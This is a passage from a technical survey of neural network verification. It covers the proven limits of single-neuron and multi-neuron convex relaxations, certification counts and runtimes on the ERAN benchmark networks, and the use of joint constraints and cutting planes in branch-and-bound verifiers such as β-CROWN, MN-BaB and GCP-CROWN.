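Another way to compute |x| is −x + 2·max(0, x). With the lower line y ≥ 0, DeepPoly gets −x ≥ −1, and with y ≥ x it gets x ≥ −1. Both bounds are too low. The triangle relaxation keeps both lines, so the output has to be at least as large as both −x and x, which gives the exact minimum. (A lower line with slope 0.5 would also work, but Baader and colleagues considered only slopes 0 and 1.)

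A convex function with several kinks needs a ReLU for each kink, and each ReLU can be active either to the left or right of its kink. The triangle relaxation is exact for every combination of directions, whereas DeepPoly with the lower line y ≥ 0 is exact for only one. The number of combinations doubles with every kink, so training has exponentially more suitable networks to find with the triangle relaxation.

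With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) receives exact bounds from triangles on every box. The proof has four steps:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. On the line x₁ = x₂, there is therefore a point with a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on that line.
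2. Within this neighbourhood, a network with a single ReLU, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·max(0, x₁ − x₂), can replace the original network without making the triangle bounds any looser.
3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).
4. After shifting and rescaling the neighbourhood, the triangle LP gives this network an upper bound of 1.5 on the square from 0 to 1, where the true maximum is 1.

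This result is stronger than the single-neuron barrier, which does not rule out that another network for the same function would avoid the problem. It is also surprising because the exact bounds are easy to find by hand. The function never decreases when an input increases, so its maximum over a box is at the upper corner and its minimum is at the lower corner.

The theorem rules out only exact bounds. Earlier work had shown that for every continuous function and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function, and even interval arithmetic on that network bounds the function's range to within that tolerance.

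The theorem also doesn't apply to OptC2V, although Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call their relaxation single-neuron. OptC2V describes the convex hull of the inputs and output of max(0, x₁ − x₂) on any box. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull, so OptC2V's bounds on x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) are exact. Baader and colleagues instead list OptC2V with the multi-neuron relaxations.

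### Relaxing a whole layer jointly is not enough

Multi-neuron relaxations are limited too. Mao and colleagues proved that even the exact convex hull of every layer can give bounds arbitrarily far from the true values (see the section on kPoly). kPoly and PRIMA use looser versions of this relaxation, so the same limit applies to them.

The proof uses a network with one pixel t between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

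u₁ = max(0, t + 1) and u₂ = max(0, t),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − ½|, using four ReLUs. As t increases from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then in another straight line to (2, 1). The output is never less than ½ on this path.

A convex relaxation of the first layer has to contain (1, ½), the midpoint between the two ends of the path. The output there is 0, so the verifier returns a minimum of 0 instead of the true minimum of ½. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the error to 500.

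Larger groups can't help, because in this example the triangle relaxation of the first layer is already its exact convex hull. The verifier loses precision when it passes the result to the next layer. It builds that layer's constraints to hold for every point in the hull, including (1, ½), so they can't exclude that point.

Mao and colleagues showed that relaxing several consecutive layers jointly doesn't always avoid this loss either, even if the number of layers grows with the depth of the network. For any fixed fraction below 100%, relaxing that share of the layers at a time still gives an arbitrarily large error on some network. To construct such a network, they separate the two parts of the network above with layers that copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, no jointly relaxed block reaches from one part to the other. The theorem also covers OptC2V, because each OptC2V inequality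 spans one weighted sum and one ReLU, which Mao and colleagues count as separate layers.

Only the convex hull of the whole network is certain to give exact bounds, and finding it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues therefore propose calling this limit the "universal convex barrier". They extended the result to sigmoid and tanh, and a revised version of their paper comes with computer-checkable proofs in Lean.

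These theorems concern the worst case. Each proof fixes a relaxation and then constructs a network on which it fails, so the theorems don't predict how large the error will be on a trained network. They do mean that no increase in group size will make the verifier complete.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons and using single-neuron relaxations for the rest. Even a few joint constraints can get past the single-neuron barrier, and restricting them to a subset avoids most of the computation. kPoly did something similar earlier by keeping the single-neuron triangle relaxation in the early layers of convolutional networks.

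### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to get exact bounds from layer-by-layer relaxations. The first is to change the network without changing the function it computes. Suppose the true output v lies between m and n, but the relaxation allows a wider range. Adding a final stage that computes

m + max(0, v − m) − max(0, v − n)

leaves every true output unchanged, since this expression equals v whenever v is between m and n. It also limits all other values to that range.

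For example, let m = 0 and n = 1, and suppose the relaxation allows any v between −1 and 2. The new stage computes p − q, where p = max(0, v) and q = max(0, v − 1). Separate triangles allow p = 4/3 and q = 0 at v = 1, so their upper bound is at least 4/3. A joint relaxation can use the fact that the two pre-activations always differ by 1. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so p − q lies between 0 and 1, and the bound is exact. kPoly would find this constraint if it grouped the two neurons together.

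This is circular as a verification method, because building the new stage requires the exact bounds m and n. Its value is theoretical, in showing that for every continuous piecewise linear function, a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for some network that computes it. By Baader and colleagues' theorem, the triangle relaxation can't do this even for the maximum of two inputs. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may therefore be more effective than with single-neuron ones, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

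The second way is to split the input region. If every layer maps a piece of the region to a convex set, taking convex hulls adds no spurious points, and the bounds on that piece are exact. In the one-pixel example, splitting at t = 0 is enough, because each half of the path is a straight line and the verifier finds the true minimum of ½ on both.

Mao and colleagues also compared how many pieces different relaxations need when the verifier splits on the signs of unstable ReLUs. In the worst case, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes far fewer. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another, single-neuron relaxations need 2^(d−1) pieces (524,288 for 20 inputs), while the joint relaxation needs one.

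This comparison counts the pieces needed to guarantee exact bounds, and it assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable. To certify an image, a verifier can stop working on a piece once its lower bound on the score difference is positive, which often happens much earlier. The best layer-by-layer relaxation also takes too long to compute on most networks, so the result doesn't show that kPoly or PRIMA would save time in practice.

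## How many images each method certifies

Theory ranks some of the relaxations but can't predict how many images each verifier will certify on a trained network. The main evidence is a test that Singh and colleagues set up for kPoly in 2019. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues repeated it on seven of its nine networks in 2020. Müller and colleagues used all nine for PRIMA, which appeared as a preprint in April 2021 and in its final version in January 2022.

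### The shared test

Eight of the networks come from ERAN's public collection, and the residual network (ResNet) comes from the public code for Wong and Kolter's training method.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 510 | ordinary | 0.026 | 960 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 810 | ordinary | 0.026 | 947 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 1,010 | ordinary | 0.015 | 972 |
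| MNIST 9×200 | 1,610 | ordinary | 0.015 | 950 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | ordinary | 0.12 | 980 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 4,852 | adversarial examples | 2/255 | 630 |
| CIFAR ConvBig | 62,464 | adversarial examples | 2/255 | 631 |
| CIFAR ResNet | 107,496 | Wong and Kolter | 8/255 | 290 |

The names of the fully connected networks are misleading. Müller and colleagues point out that 6×100 has five hidden layers and 9×200 has eight, and they rename the networks accordingly. The older names are more common, but the table gives the corrected neuron counts. The final PRIMA paper gives 48,064 neurons for the MNIST ConvBig network, while earlier papers gave 34,688.

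For every verifier, the researchers take the first 1,000 test images, drop those the network misclassifies, and try to certify each remaining image at the fixed radius ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the perturbation region excludes values outside this range.

Singh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult radii, which strongly affects the counts. At ε = 0.015, DeepPoly certifies 27% of the correctly classified images on the 9×200 network. The DeepPoly paper reports 69% at ε = 0.01, apparently for the same network, but on only 100 images. At a small enough radius, all the methods would certify nearly every image, and the test would not distinguish between them.

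Some of the remaining images are not robust, so no sound verifier can certify them. To estimate how many, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues attacked each image with 20 steps of gradient descent from 100 random starting points, or 10 on MNIST ConvBig and CIFAR ConvSmall. The number of images on which the attack failed is an upper limit on the number a sound verifier can certify. Müller and colleagues later lowered this limit for the convolutional networks.

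### Counts and runtimes

Each cell gives the number of certified images, followed by the average number of seconds per image.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 160 (0.7) | 201 (51) | 279 (8.7) | 429 (137) | 441 (307) | 510 (159) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 182 (1.4) | 223 (386) | 269 (19) | 384 (759) | 369 (171) | 428 (301) | 820 |
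| MNIST 6×200 | 292 (2.4) | 344 (218) | 477 (25) | 601 (403) | 574 (187) | 690 (224) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259 (5.6) | 307 (2,825) | 392 (57) | 528 (3,451) | 506 (464) | 612 (395) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 (0.9) | 242 (23) | 274 (5.3) | 436 (55) | 347 (477) | 640 (51) | 733 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 (7.4) | 743 (25) | 691 (16) | 771 (102) | 736 (40) | 775 (5.5) | 790 |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 359 (2.8) | 373 (38) | 390 (15) | 398 (105) | 399 (86) | 458 (16) | 481 |
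| CIFAR ConvBig | 421 (43) | – | – | – | 459 (346) | 482 (128) | 550 |
| CIFAR ResNet | 243 (12) | – | – | – | 245 (91) | 248 (1.9) | 248 |

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues produced the results for the triangle LP, FastC2V and OptC2V, and the DeepPoly results in the first seven rows. The kPoly results and the last two DeepPoly results come from Singh and colleagues, and the PRIMA results from Müller and colleagues. The last column gives the lowest limit from these papers.

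The 9×200 network, for example, classifies 950 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 39 of them, which leaves 911. DeepPoly certifies 259 of these, or 28%. The triangle LP certifies 34%, FastC2V 43%, kPoly 56% and OptC2V 58%. PRIMA certifies the most, 67%, and leaves 299 images undecided.

The methods also differ greatly in speed on this network. At the average times in the table, processing all 950 images takes about an hour and a half with DeepPoly, 15 hours with FastC2V, just over four days with PRIMA and 38 days with OptC2V.

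The same conversion for all nine networks gives these shares of the upper limit, in per cent:

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 19 | 24 | 33 | 51 | 52 | 61 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 47 | 45 | 52 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 32 | 38 | 53 | 67 | 64 | 77 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 28 | 34 | 43 | 58 | 56 | 67 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 22 | 33 | 37 | 59 | 47 | 87 |
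| MNIST ConvBig | 83 | 94 | 87 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| CIFAR ConvSmall | 75 | 78 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| CIFAR ConvBig | 77 | – | – | – | 83 | 88 |
| CIFAR ResNet | 98 | – | – | – | 99 | 100 |

These shares are probably too low, because a stronger attack would reduce the upper limit. On MNIST ConvBig, the limit fell from 831 in the OptC2V paper to 804 in the PRIMA preprint and 790 in its final version. On CIFAR ConvBig, it fell from 613 in the preprint to 550 in the final version. The limits for the fully connected networks have not changed since 2020, so some of the images counted as verifier failures may have adversarial examples that nobody has found.

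### FastC2V and the triangle LP

FastC2V certifies between 17 and 133 more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks. It is faster on all seven, by a factor of about 50 on 9×200, and its average time is under a minute on every network. The LP is close to the best possible result for a verifier limited by the single-neuron barrier, so the results on the six networks show that the barrier matters in practice and that a verifier can get past it without an LP solver.

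The exception is MNIST ConvBig, where the LP certifies 743 images and FastC2V 691. The LP takes 25 seconds per image on ConvBig and 47 minutes on 9×200, even though ConvBig has about 30 times as many neurons. It is probably faster on ConvBig because training with DiffAI makes most ReLUs stable, so few neurons need an LP and the LPs are small.

Adding OptC2V's inequalities to the LP certifies more images on every network, for a moderate increase in time. OptC2V takes 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as the plain LP on six networks, and 4.1 times as long on MNIST ConvBig. The paper's text gives a range of 1.2 to 2.7, which doesn't match its figures for ConvBig. On 9×200, OptC2V certifies 221 more images than the LP and takes 22% more time. Most of the time is therefore spent solving LPs for every neuron, and a smaller part is due to the added inequalities.

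Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest a hybrid that uses OptC2V in the early layers, where tighter bounds have the most effect, and FastC2V in the rest. They expect it could come close to OptC2V's precision in about FastC2V's time, but they did not test it.

### OptC2V, kPoly and PRIMA

OptC2V certifies more images than kPoly on five networks and fewer on two. Neither relaxation is tighter than the other in principle, so mixed results are unsurprising. On CIFAR ConvSmall, kPoly leads by one image, 399 to 398, which is too small a difference to matter. Its only meaningful lead is on 6×100, where it certifies 441 images to OptC2V's 429. This is the only fully connected network on which kPoly used groups of three neurons. On the other three fully connected networks, it used pairs, and OptC2V certifies 15 to 27 more images.

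Whether OptC2V or kPoly is faster depends on the network. OptC2V is about nine times as fast on MNIST ConvSmall, but kPoly is about seven times as fast on 9×200.

The counts also don't show whether the two methods certify the same images. If each certifies many images that the other can't, an LP with both kinds of inequality could certify considerably more than either method alone. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues think the two could be combined.

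PRIMA certifies the most images on every network. It certifies 44 to 89 more than the better of kPoly and OptC2V on the fully connected networks, and 204 more on MNIST ConvSmall. It is also faster than both on most networks, except 6×100, where OptC2V is slightly faster, and 9×100 and 6×200, where kPoly is. Its relaxation isn't guaranteed to be tighter than kPoly's, but on these networks it evidently gains more precision from using more groups than it loses by approximating the hulls.

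### Networks trained for robustness

On the five networks with ordinary training, kPoly certifies between 187 and 282 more images than DeepPoly does in the same paper. On the other four, it certifies only 25, 40, 38 and 2 more. There is much less left to prove on those four networks, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that joint constraints work less well on them.

A better measure is the share of undecided images that the joint constraints certify. On 6×100, DeepPoly leaves 682 images that it can't certify and the attack can't break, and kPoly certifies 281 of them, or 41%. The share is between 29% and 46% on all five ordinarily trained networks. It is 32% on MNIST ConvBig, 33% on CIFAR ConvSmall and 29% on CIFAR ConvBig. On the ResNet, kPoly certifies two of five undecided images, which are too few to support a conclusion. So kPoly certifies roughly a third of the undecided images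 with either kind of training, and the gains shrink mainly because DeepPoly has already certified most of the images that any method could.

DeepPoly does well on these networks because training has favoured weights for which simple relaxations are tight. This training also lowers accuracy. MNIST ConvBig misclassifies 71 of the 1,000 images, compared with 20 for ConvSmall, and the ResNet misclassifies 710. For this reason, Müller and colleagues regard the ordinarily trained networks as the more relevant test. They also note that the ResNet is so heavily regularised that an exact MILP verifier can handle it. PRIMA decides all 290 images that the ResNet classifies correctly. It certifies 248, and the other 42 have adversarial examples.

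On such networks, using a solver doesn't make up for a looser starting relaxation. RefineZono, which refines DeepZ with LPs and MILPs, certifies 648 images on MNIST ConvBig, 347 on CIFAR ConvSmall and 305 on CIFAR ConvBig. DeepPoly certifies 711, 359 and 421 in the same experiments without a solver, and takes at most a fourteenth of the time.

Rows with different training also have different radii, so their counts aren't directly comparable. The radius for MNIST ConvBig is 20 times that for 9×200, yet every method certifies more images for ConvBig.

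### What the counts do not isolate

The table compares complete verifiers in the everyday sense, meaning whole software systems, and they differ in more than their relaxations.

On the convolutional networks, the triangle LP and OptC2V compute the bounds of hidden neurons by solving LPs, while kPoly takes these bounds from DeepPoly. This probably explains why the triangle LP certifies more images than kPoly on MNIST ConvBig (743 versus 736). It may also explain part of OptC2V's 89-image lead over kPoly on MNIST ConvSmall.

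On the fully connected networks, kPoly and PRIMA both tighten the bounds for the second ReLU layer with a MILP, which encodes the ReLUs exactly. OptC2V uses no MILP. Müller and colleagues measured the MILP's effect on the first 100 images for the 6×100 network. PRIMA certified 45 images with joint constraints and LP-refined bounds, and adding the MILP for the second layer raised this to 54. If the effect is similar on all 1,000 images, the MILP accounts for about 90 of the 510 images PRIMA certifies, which is more than PRIMA's lead of 81 over OptC2V. The MILP matters less when comparing PRIMA with kPoly, which also uses one.

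On the convolutional networks, PRIMA also encodes some neurons in the last one or two layers exactly, and kPoly does not. MNIST ConvSmall has only three layers, so this may explain much of the gap between the 640 images PRIMA certifies there and kPoly's 347. On 6×100, exactly encoding 100 neurons in each of the last two layers raised the number of certified images from 28 to 35 without refining the bounds, and from 54 to 60 with refinement.

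Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly certifies 711 images on MNIST ConvBig, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report 652 with their own implementation. The counts match on five of the other six networks. On the sixth, MNIST ConvSmall, the newer implementation certifies 162 images instead of 158, which makes sense because it also computes interval bounds and keeps the better of the two bounds for each neuron. The same change should have raised the count on ConvBig too, so it is unclear why the count there is 59 lower.

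This discrepancy can change which method appears to certify more images. FastC2V certifies 691 images on this network, 39 more than the DeepPoly implementation it builds on but 20 fewer than the original DeepPoly. It is therefore much safer to compare results within one paper than across papers.

The LP-based counts lack DeepPoly's protection against rounding errors. The LP and OptC2V results on the three convolutional networks are for copies of those networks with very small weights set to zero.

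Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran sequential C++ code on a 2.3 GHz server processor. Singh and colleagues used a 10-core desktop processor for the fully connected networks and a 14-core server processor for the rest. For the convolutional networks, Müller and colleagues used a 16-core machine with a graphics card, which GPUPoly used for the initial analysis. The difference between 102 seconds for OptC2V and 5.5 seconds for PRIMA on MNIST ConvBig therefore reflects the hardware as well as the method.

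The average runtimes for kPoly and PRIMA include the images that the fast first analysis certifies on its own. On MNIST ConvBig, kPoly averages 40 seconds per image and DeepPoly averages 21. DeepPoly certifies 711 of the 929 images, so all the extra time comes from the remaining 218, which take kPoly about 80 seconds longer than DeepPoly on average.

### How far the numbers move

The number of images PRIMA certified changed between the preprint and the final version of its paper, even though the method stayed the same. The count fell from 624 to 612 on 9×200 and rose from 446 to 458 on CIFAR ConvSmall. Differences of about ten images between papers are therefore too small to rank two methods.

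On the ResNet, the preprint reports 249 certified images, but the final version gives an upper limit of 248. A sound verifier can't certify more images than the limit, so either the set-up changed between versions or one of the numbers is wrong.

The preprint also included results for β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, which certified more images than PRIMA on both CIFAR networks trained on adversarial examples. The final paper leaves out these results because Müller and colleagues could not run the public version of β-CROWN on these networks without soundness problems.

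On the ordinarily trained networks, the three strongest methods certify between 185 and 482 more images than DeepPoly. These gaps are far larger than any of the discrepancies above, so the main pattern still holds. The order of OptC2V and kPoly is much less certain.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Most of these counts come from the methods' developers, who choose the networks, radii and settings, so independent tests are a useful check. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reran PRIMA's published software on its sigmoid benchmarks and reports that adding a refinement procedure certified more images. *CAPM* (2024) adapted the test to convolutional networks with max-pooling, for which it found no earlier verification results, and used PRIMA with the original paper's settings.

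The broadest comparison is by Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey that its authors updated until 2022. They built a common toolbox for more than 20 verification and training methods and tested the verifiers on networks of various sizes. Their main findings on deterministic verifiers are:

- On fairly small networks, complete verifiers are the best choice.
- On larger networks, linear relaxations usually do best. Complete verifiers are too slow there, and other methods are so loose that they certify almost nothing.
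- Even linear relaxations can't handle very large networks, and they certify far fewer images than attacks would allow.
- Robust training helps mainly when the verifier matches the training method. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN with interval arithmetic, those two verifiers certify many images and the others fail.

The last finding limits what we can learn from the four robustly trained networks in the ERAN test. For example, the ResNet's training method uses bounds much like DeepPoly's, so DeepPoly's 98% on the ResNet is weak evidence of how it would perform on a network trained another way.

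Li and colleagues also rank the types of relaxation from tightest to loosest: multi-neuron relaxations, semidefinite relaxations (a more powerful kind of convex relaxation that takes much longer to solve), the triangle LP, DeepPoly's type, DeepZ's type and intervals. The order is proven only from DeepZ's type up to the triangle LP, and only when the intermediate bounds are equal. The top two places are based on empirical observations in earlier papers, so the ranking is not independent evidence for kPoly or PRIMA.

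Their list of the best published results up to August 2022 includes a network trained for interval arithmetic that reaches a certified accuracy of 93.1% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. ERAN's ConvBig network can't exceed 79% at the same radius, even with a perfect verifier, because attacks succeed on too many images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a network verified with bounds of DeepPoly's type reaches 60.5%, while the limit for ERAN's ConvBig is 55%. The test sets may not match exactly, since the ERAN test uses only 1,000 images. But better training can gain more certified images than a tighter relaxation, so tighter relaxations matter most when the network can't be retrained.

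## Using the constraints inside branch-and-bound

PRIMA leaves 299 images undecided on the 9×200 network, and no layer-by-layer convex relaxation is guaranteed to decide them all. Branch-and-bound can, given enough time, by splitting the problem into cases with fewer unstable ReLUs and bounding each case with a relaxation. The relaxations from the earlier sections can therefore be used in a complete verifier.

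### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

To prove that a score difference is positive, a branch-and-bound verifier

1. computes a lower bound over the whole perturbation region, and stops if the bound is positive;
2. otherwise picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with x ≥ 0 and y = x, the other with x ≤ 0 and y = 0;
3. computes a lower bound for each subproblem and discards those with a positive bound;
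4. repeats steps 2 and 3 on the remaining subproblems.

If no subproblem remains, the verifier has proved the property. If it finds an image in the region with a negative score difference, it has a counterexample. It can look for one by running the real network on the pixel values that minimize the linear lower bound.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates branch-and-bound with an initial bound of −3. Splitting one neuron gives two subproblems with bounds of −2 and 0.5. The verifier discards the second and splits the first again.

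A verifier could also split the pixel intervals, but this is inefficient with hundreds of pixels. Splitting ReLUs can still produce exponentially many subproblems, so it matters a great deal which neuron the verifier splits. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this choice as the deciding factor in scalability.

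### A case with two neurons

The one-pixel network from the first section illustrates the effect of a split. Its pixel z lies in [−1, 1], both hidden neurons compute max(0, z), and the score difference is 0.3 + y₂ − y₁. The triangle LP gives a lower bound of −0.2, mainly because it allows y₁ to be as high as 0.5z + 0.5.

Now split the first neuron:

- If z ≥ 0, then y₁ = z. The lower line y₂ ≥ z gives 0.3 + y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.3.
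- If z ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0. The lower line y₂ ≥ 0 gives the same bound.

Both bounds are exact, although the verifier still relaxes the second neuron. The split removed the error of the first neuron's upper line, which was the only error that mattered here.

The number of splits the proof needs depends on the relaxation. With the triangle LP or optimised slopes, the verifier computes three bounds, one for the whole region and one for each subproblem. DeepPoly always uses y₂ ≥ 0 here, so for z ≥ 0 it gets only 0.3 − z ≥ −0.7 and has to split the second neuron too, which makes five bounds in total. A joint relaxation of both neurons proves the property with one bound and no splits, but the verifier first has to compute the joint constraints.

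### Enforcing the splits with multipliers

In the DeepPoly case, one subproblem from the second split has z ≥ 0 for the first neuron and z ≤ 0 for the second. Here y₁ = z and y₂ = 0, so the score difference is 0.3 − z. Only z = 0 satisfies both conditions, so the true minimum is 0.3. But ordinary back-substitution minimises over the whole interval from −1 to 1 and returns −0.7. No unstable ReLU remains to split, so the proof fails.

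Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch-and-bound can be incomplete for this kind of reason, even if it bounds every subproblem with a sound method. An LP solver avoids this by including the split conditions as constraints. β-CROWN, a 2021 extension of CROWN, includes them in back-substitution instead.

It does so with a non-negative multiplier β for each split. In the example, z ≤ 0 means that βz is never positive, so adding it can only lower the expression:

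0.3 − z ≥ 0.3 − z + βz.

With β = 1, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.3. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for good values by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for the lower slopes. Once the verifier has split all ReLUs, the remaining problem is linear and the best multipliers give the exact minimum.

### Adding a joint constraint without an LP solver

The same technique works for the constraints of kPoly and PRIMA. Suppose back-substitution has reached the outputs y of a ReLU layer and has the lower bound a·y + c. Let a joint constraint on the layer's pre-activations x and outputs y be

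p·y + q·x ≤ r.

Then for every γ ≥ 0,

a·y + c ≥ a·y + c + γ(p·y + q·x − r)
= (a + γp)·y + γq·x + c − γr.

The verifier replaces each output with its lower or upper line, depending on the sign of its coefficient in a + γp, and continues back toward the input pixels. The constraint changes the coefficients, but the calculation still consists of matrix operations that run well on a GPU.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 1], with x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. Suppose the score difference is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂, whose true minimum is 0.5. Back-substitution with the triangles' upper lines gives 0.5 − z₁ ≥ −0.5, so it can't prove the property. The joint constraint from the kPoly section is

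2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.

With multiplier γ, the expression becomes

2.5 − 2γ − (1 − 2γ)(y₁ + y₂) − γ(x₁ + x₂).

As long as γ is at most ½, the outputs have non-positive coefficients, so the verifier inserts the upper lines, which sum to z₁ + 2. Since x₁ + x₂ = 2z₁, the result is

0.5 + 2γ − z₁ ≥ 2γ − 0.5.

Raising γ from 0 to ½ raises the bound steadily from −0.5 to 0.5, the exact minimum. Beyond ½, the outputs have positive coefficients, so the verifier inserts their lower lines. With y ≥ 0 as the lower line, the bound falls to −1.5 at γ = 1. The verifier therefore has to find a suitable multiplier by gradient steps, but the bound is still valid if it stops early.

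### MN-BaB

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) builds this calculation into a complete verifier called MN-BaB. MN-BaB computes PRIMA's joint constraints and gives each one a multiplier γ. At every ReLU layer, back-substitution first adds the joint constraints, then inserts the single-neuron lines with adjustable slopes, and finally adds the split conditions with their multipliers β.

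After the last substitution, the bound is a linear function of the pixels, a·z + c. If z₀ is the original image, its minimum over the perturbation region is

a·z₀ − ε·Σ|aᵢ| + c.

MN-BaB increases this value by taking gradient steps on all the slopes and multipliers together. It computes intermediate bounds in the same way. This would otherwise require two sets of parameters for every neuron, so MN-BaB saves memory by sharing parameters among the neurons of each layer.

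Earlier rules for choosing which neuron to split next ignore joint constraints when estimating how much a split would improve the bound. Ferrari and colleagues therefore introduced Active Constraint Score (ACS), which favours neurons with large coefficients in constraints that have large multipliers. A large multiplier indicates that a constraint strongly affects the bound. A further adjustment divides each score by the estimated computation that the split requires.

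The ablation covers two residual networks with the same architecture, ResNet6-A and the more heavily regularised ResNet6-B. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images were certified at ε = 1/255, with the average seconds per image in brackets. BaBSR is an earlier branching rule.

| Network | Branching | Without joint constraints | With joint constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | none | 30 (0.4) | 39 (13.2) |
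| ResNet6-A | BaBSR | 42 (247.1) | 47 (212.8) |
| ResNet6-A | BaBSR, cost-adjusted | 46 (219.3) | 48 (202.7) |
| ResNet6-A | ACS, cost-adjusted | – | 55 (170.7) |
| ResNet6-B | none | 58 (0.7) | 61 (4.1) |
| ResNet6-B | BaBSR | 61 (78.3) | 63 (65.5) |
| ResNet6-B | BaBSR, cost-adjusted | 63 (64.9) | 65 (51.1) |
| ResNet6-B | ACS, cost-adjusted | – | 67 (37.8) |

With the branching rule held fixed, the joint constraints increase the number of verified images by two to five. Ferrari and colleagues say the constraints let them verify 20% more samples on ResNet6-A, but that figure compares 46 images with 55 and so includes the effect of switching to ACS. Crediting the constraints is partly fair, since ACS can't work without them. The paper's headline gain of up to 28% is also relative. It apparently refers to a third network, on which MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images and β-CROWN certified 18.

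The effect on the search is much larger. MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to prove the same lower bound with the joint constraints than without them. Average times fell far less because each bound takes longer to compute and images that time out with or without the constraints dominate the average.

On the CIFAR ConvBig network from the ERAN test, MN-BaB certified 515 of the first 1,000 images, compared with 503 for β-CROWN and 482 for PRIMA.

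### GCP-CROWN

Each constraint in MN-BaB describes neurons of one layer. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accepts any linear inequality over pre-activations, post-activations and the variables δ from the mixed-integer formulation, and a single inequality can involve several layers. The variable δ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one.

The variables δ require a change to back-substitution. The triangle's upper line comes from a weighted average of two mixed-integer constraints, y ≤ uδ and y ≤ x − l(1 − δ), with weights that make δ cancel. If a cutting plane adds a term sδ to the expression being minimised, and y has the coefficient −a with a > 0, different weights are needed to cancel δ. The slope of the upper line then becomes

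(u − s/a)/(u − l)

as long as this value lies between 0 and 1. Without a cutting plane, s = 0 and the slope is the usual u/(u − l). The multipliers of the cutting planes thus adjust the upper lines, whereas α-CROWN adjusts only the lower ones.

GCP-CROWN generates the inequalities with CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. Zhang and colleagues turn off the solver's branching and use it only to find cutting planes. CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. CPLEX derives the cuts for the original problem, so they remain valid in every subproblem. GCP-CROWN works on the subproblems with the highest bounds first, which leaves the difficult ones until stronger cuts are available.

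Without cuts, GCP-CROWN is identical to β-CROWN. On oval20, a benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, the averages per property were:

| Network | β-CROWN branches | β-CROWN seconds | GCP-CROWN branches | GCP-CROWN seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018 | 118.2 | 2,581 | 4.1 |
| Wide | 116,913 | 78.3 | 2,095 | 3.0 |
| Deep | 41 | 5.7 | 111 | 3.9 |

The difference in time between β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN depends heavily on a few properties. GCP-CROWN decided every property, but on the base network β-CROWN failed to decide 3 of the 100 within an hour. Those three account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and it averaged about 11 seconds on the rest.

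De Palma and colleagues' Active Set solver can use OptC2V's inequalities inside branch-and-bound. On the same benchmark, with BaBSR branching on the base network, it left 7% of the properties undecided, while a solver for the plain triangle relaxation left 20%. Active Set also visited about a sixteenth as many branches.

Zhang and colleagues examined the cuts for 39 difficult properties of a related benchmark, oval21. The solver had produced 65,647 cuts, and 99.5% of them involved several layers. Without any splits, the cuts raised the average lower bound by 0.51, from −2.54, but proved only four of the properties. The researchers conclude that constraints within a single layer are not optimal in general, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' theorem on layer-by-layer relaxations. But the experiment didn't test single-layer cuts separately, so the count shows only which cuts the solver produced.

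### BICCOS

On larger networks, the mixed-integer solver may return no cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that avoids the solver by deriving cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved.

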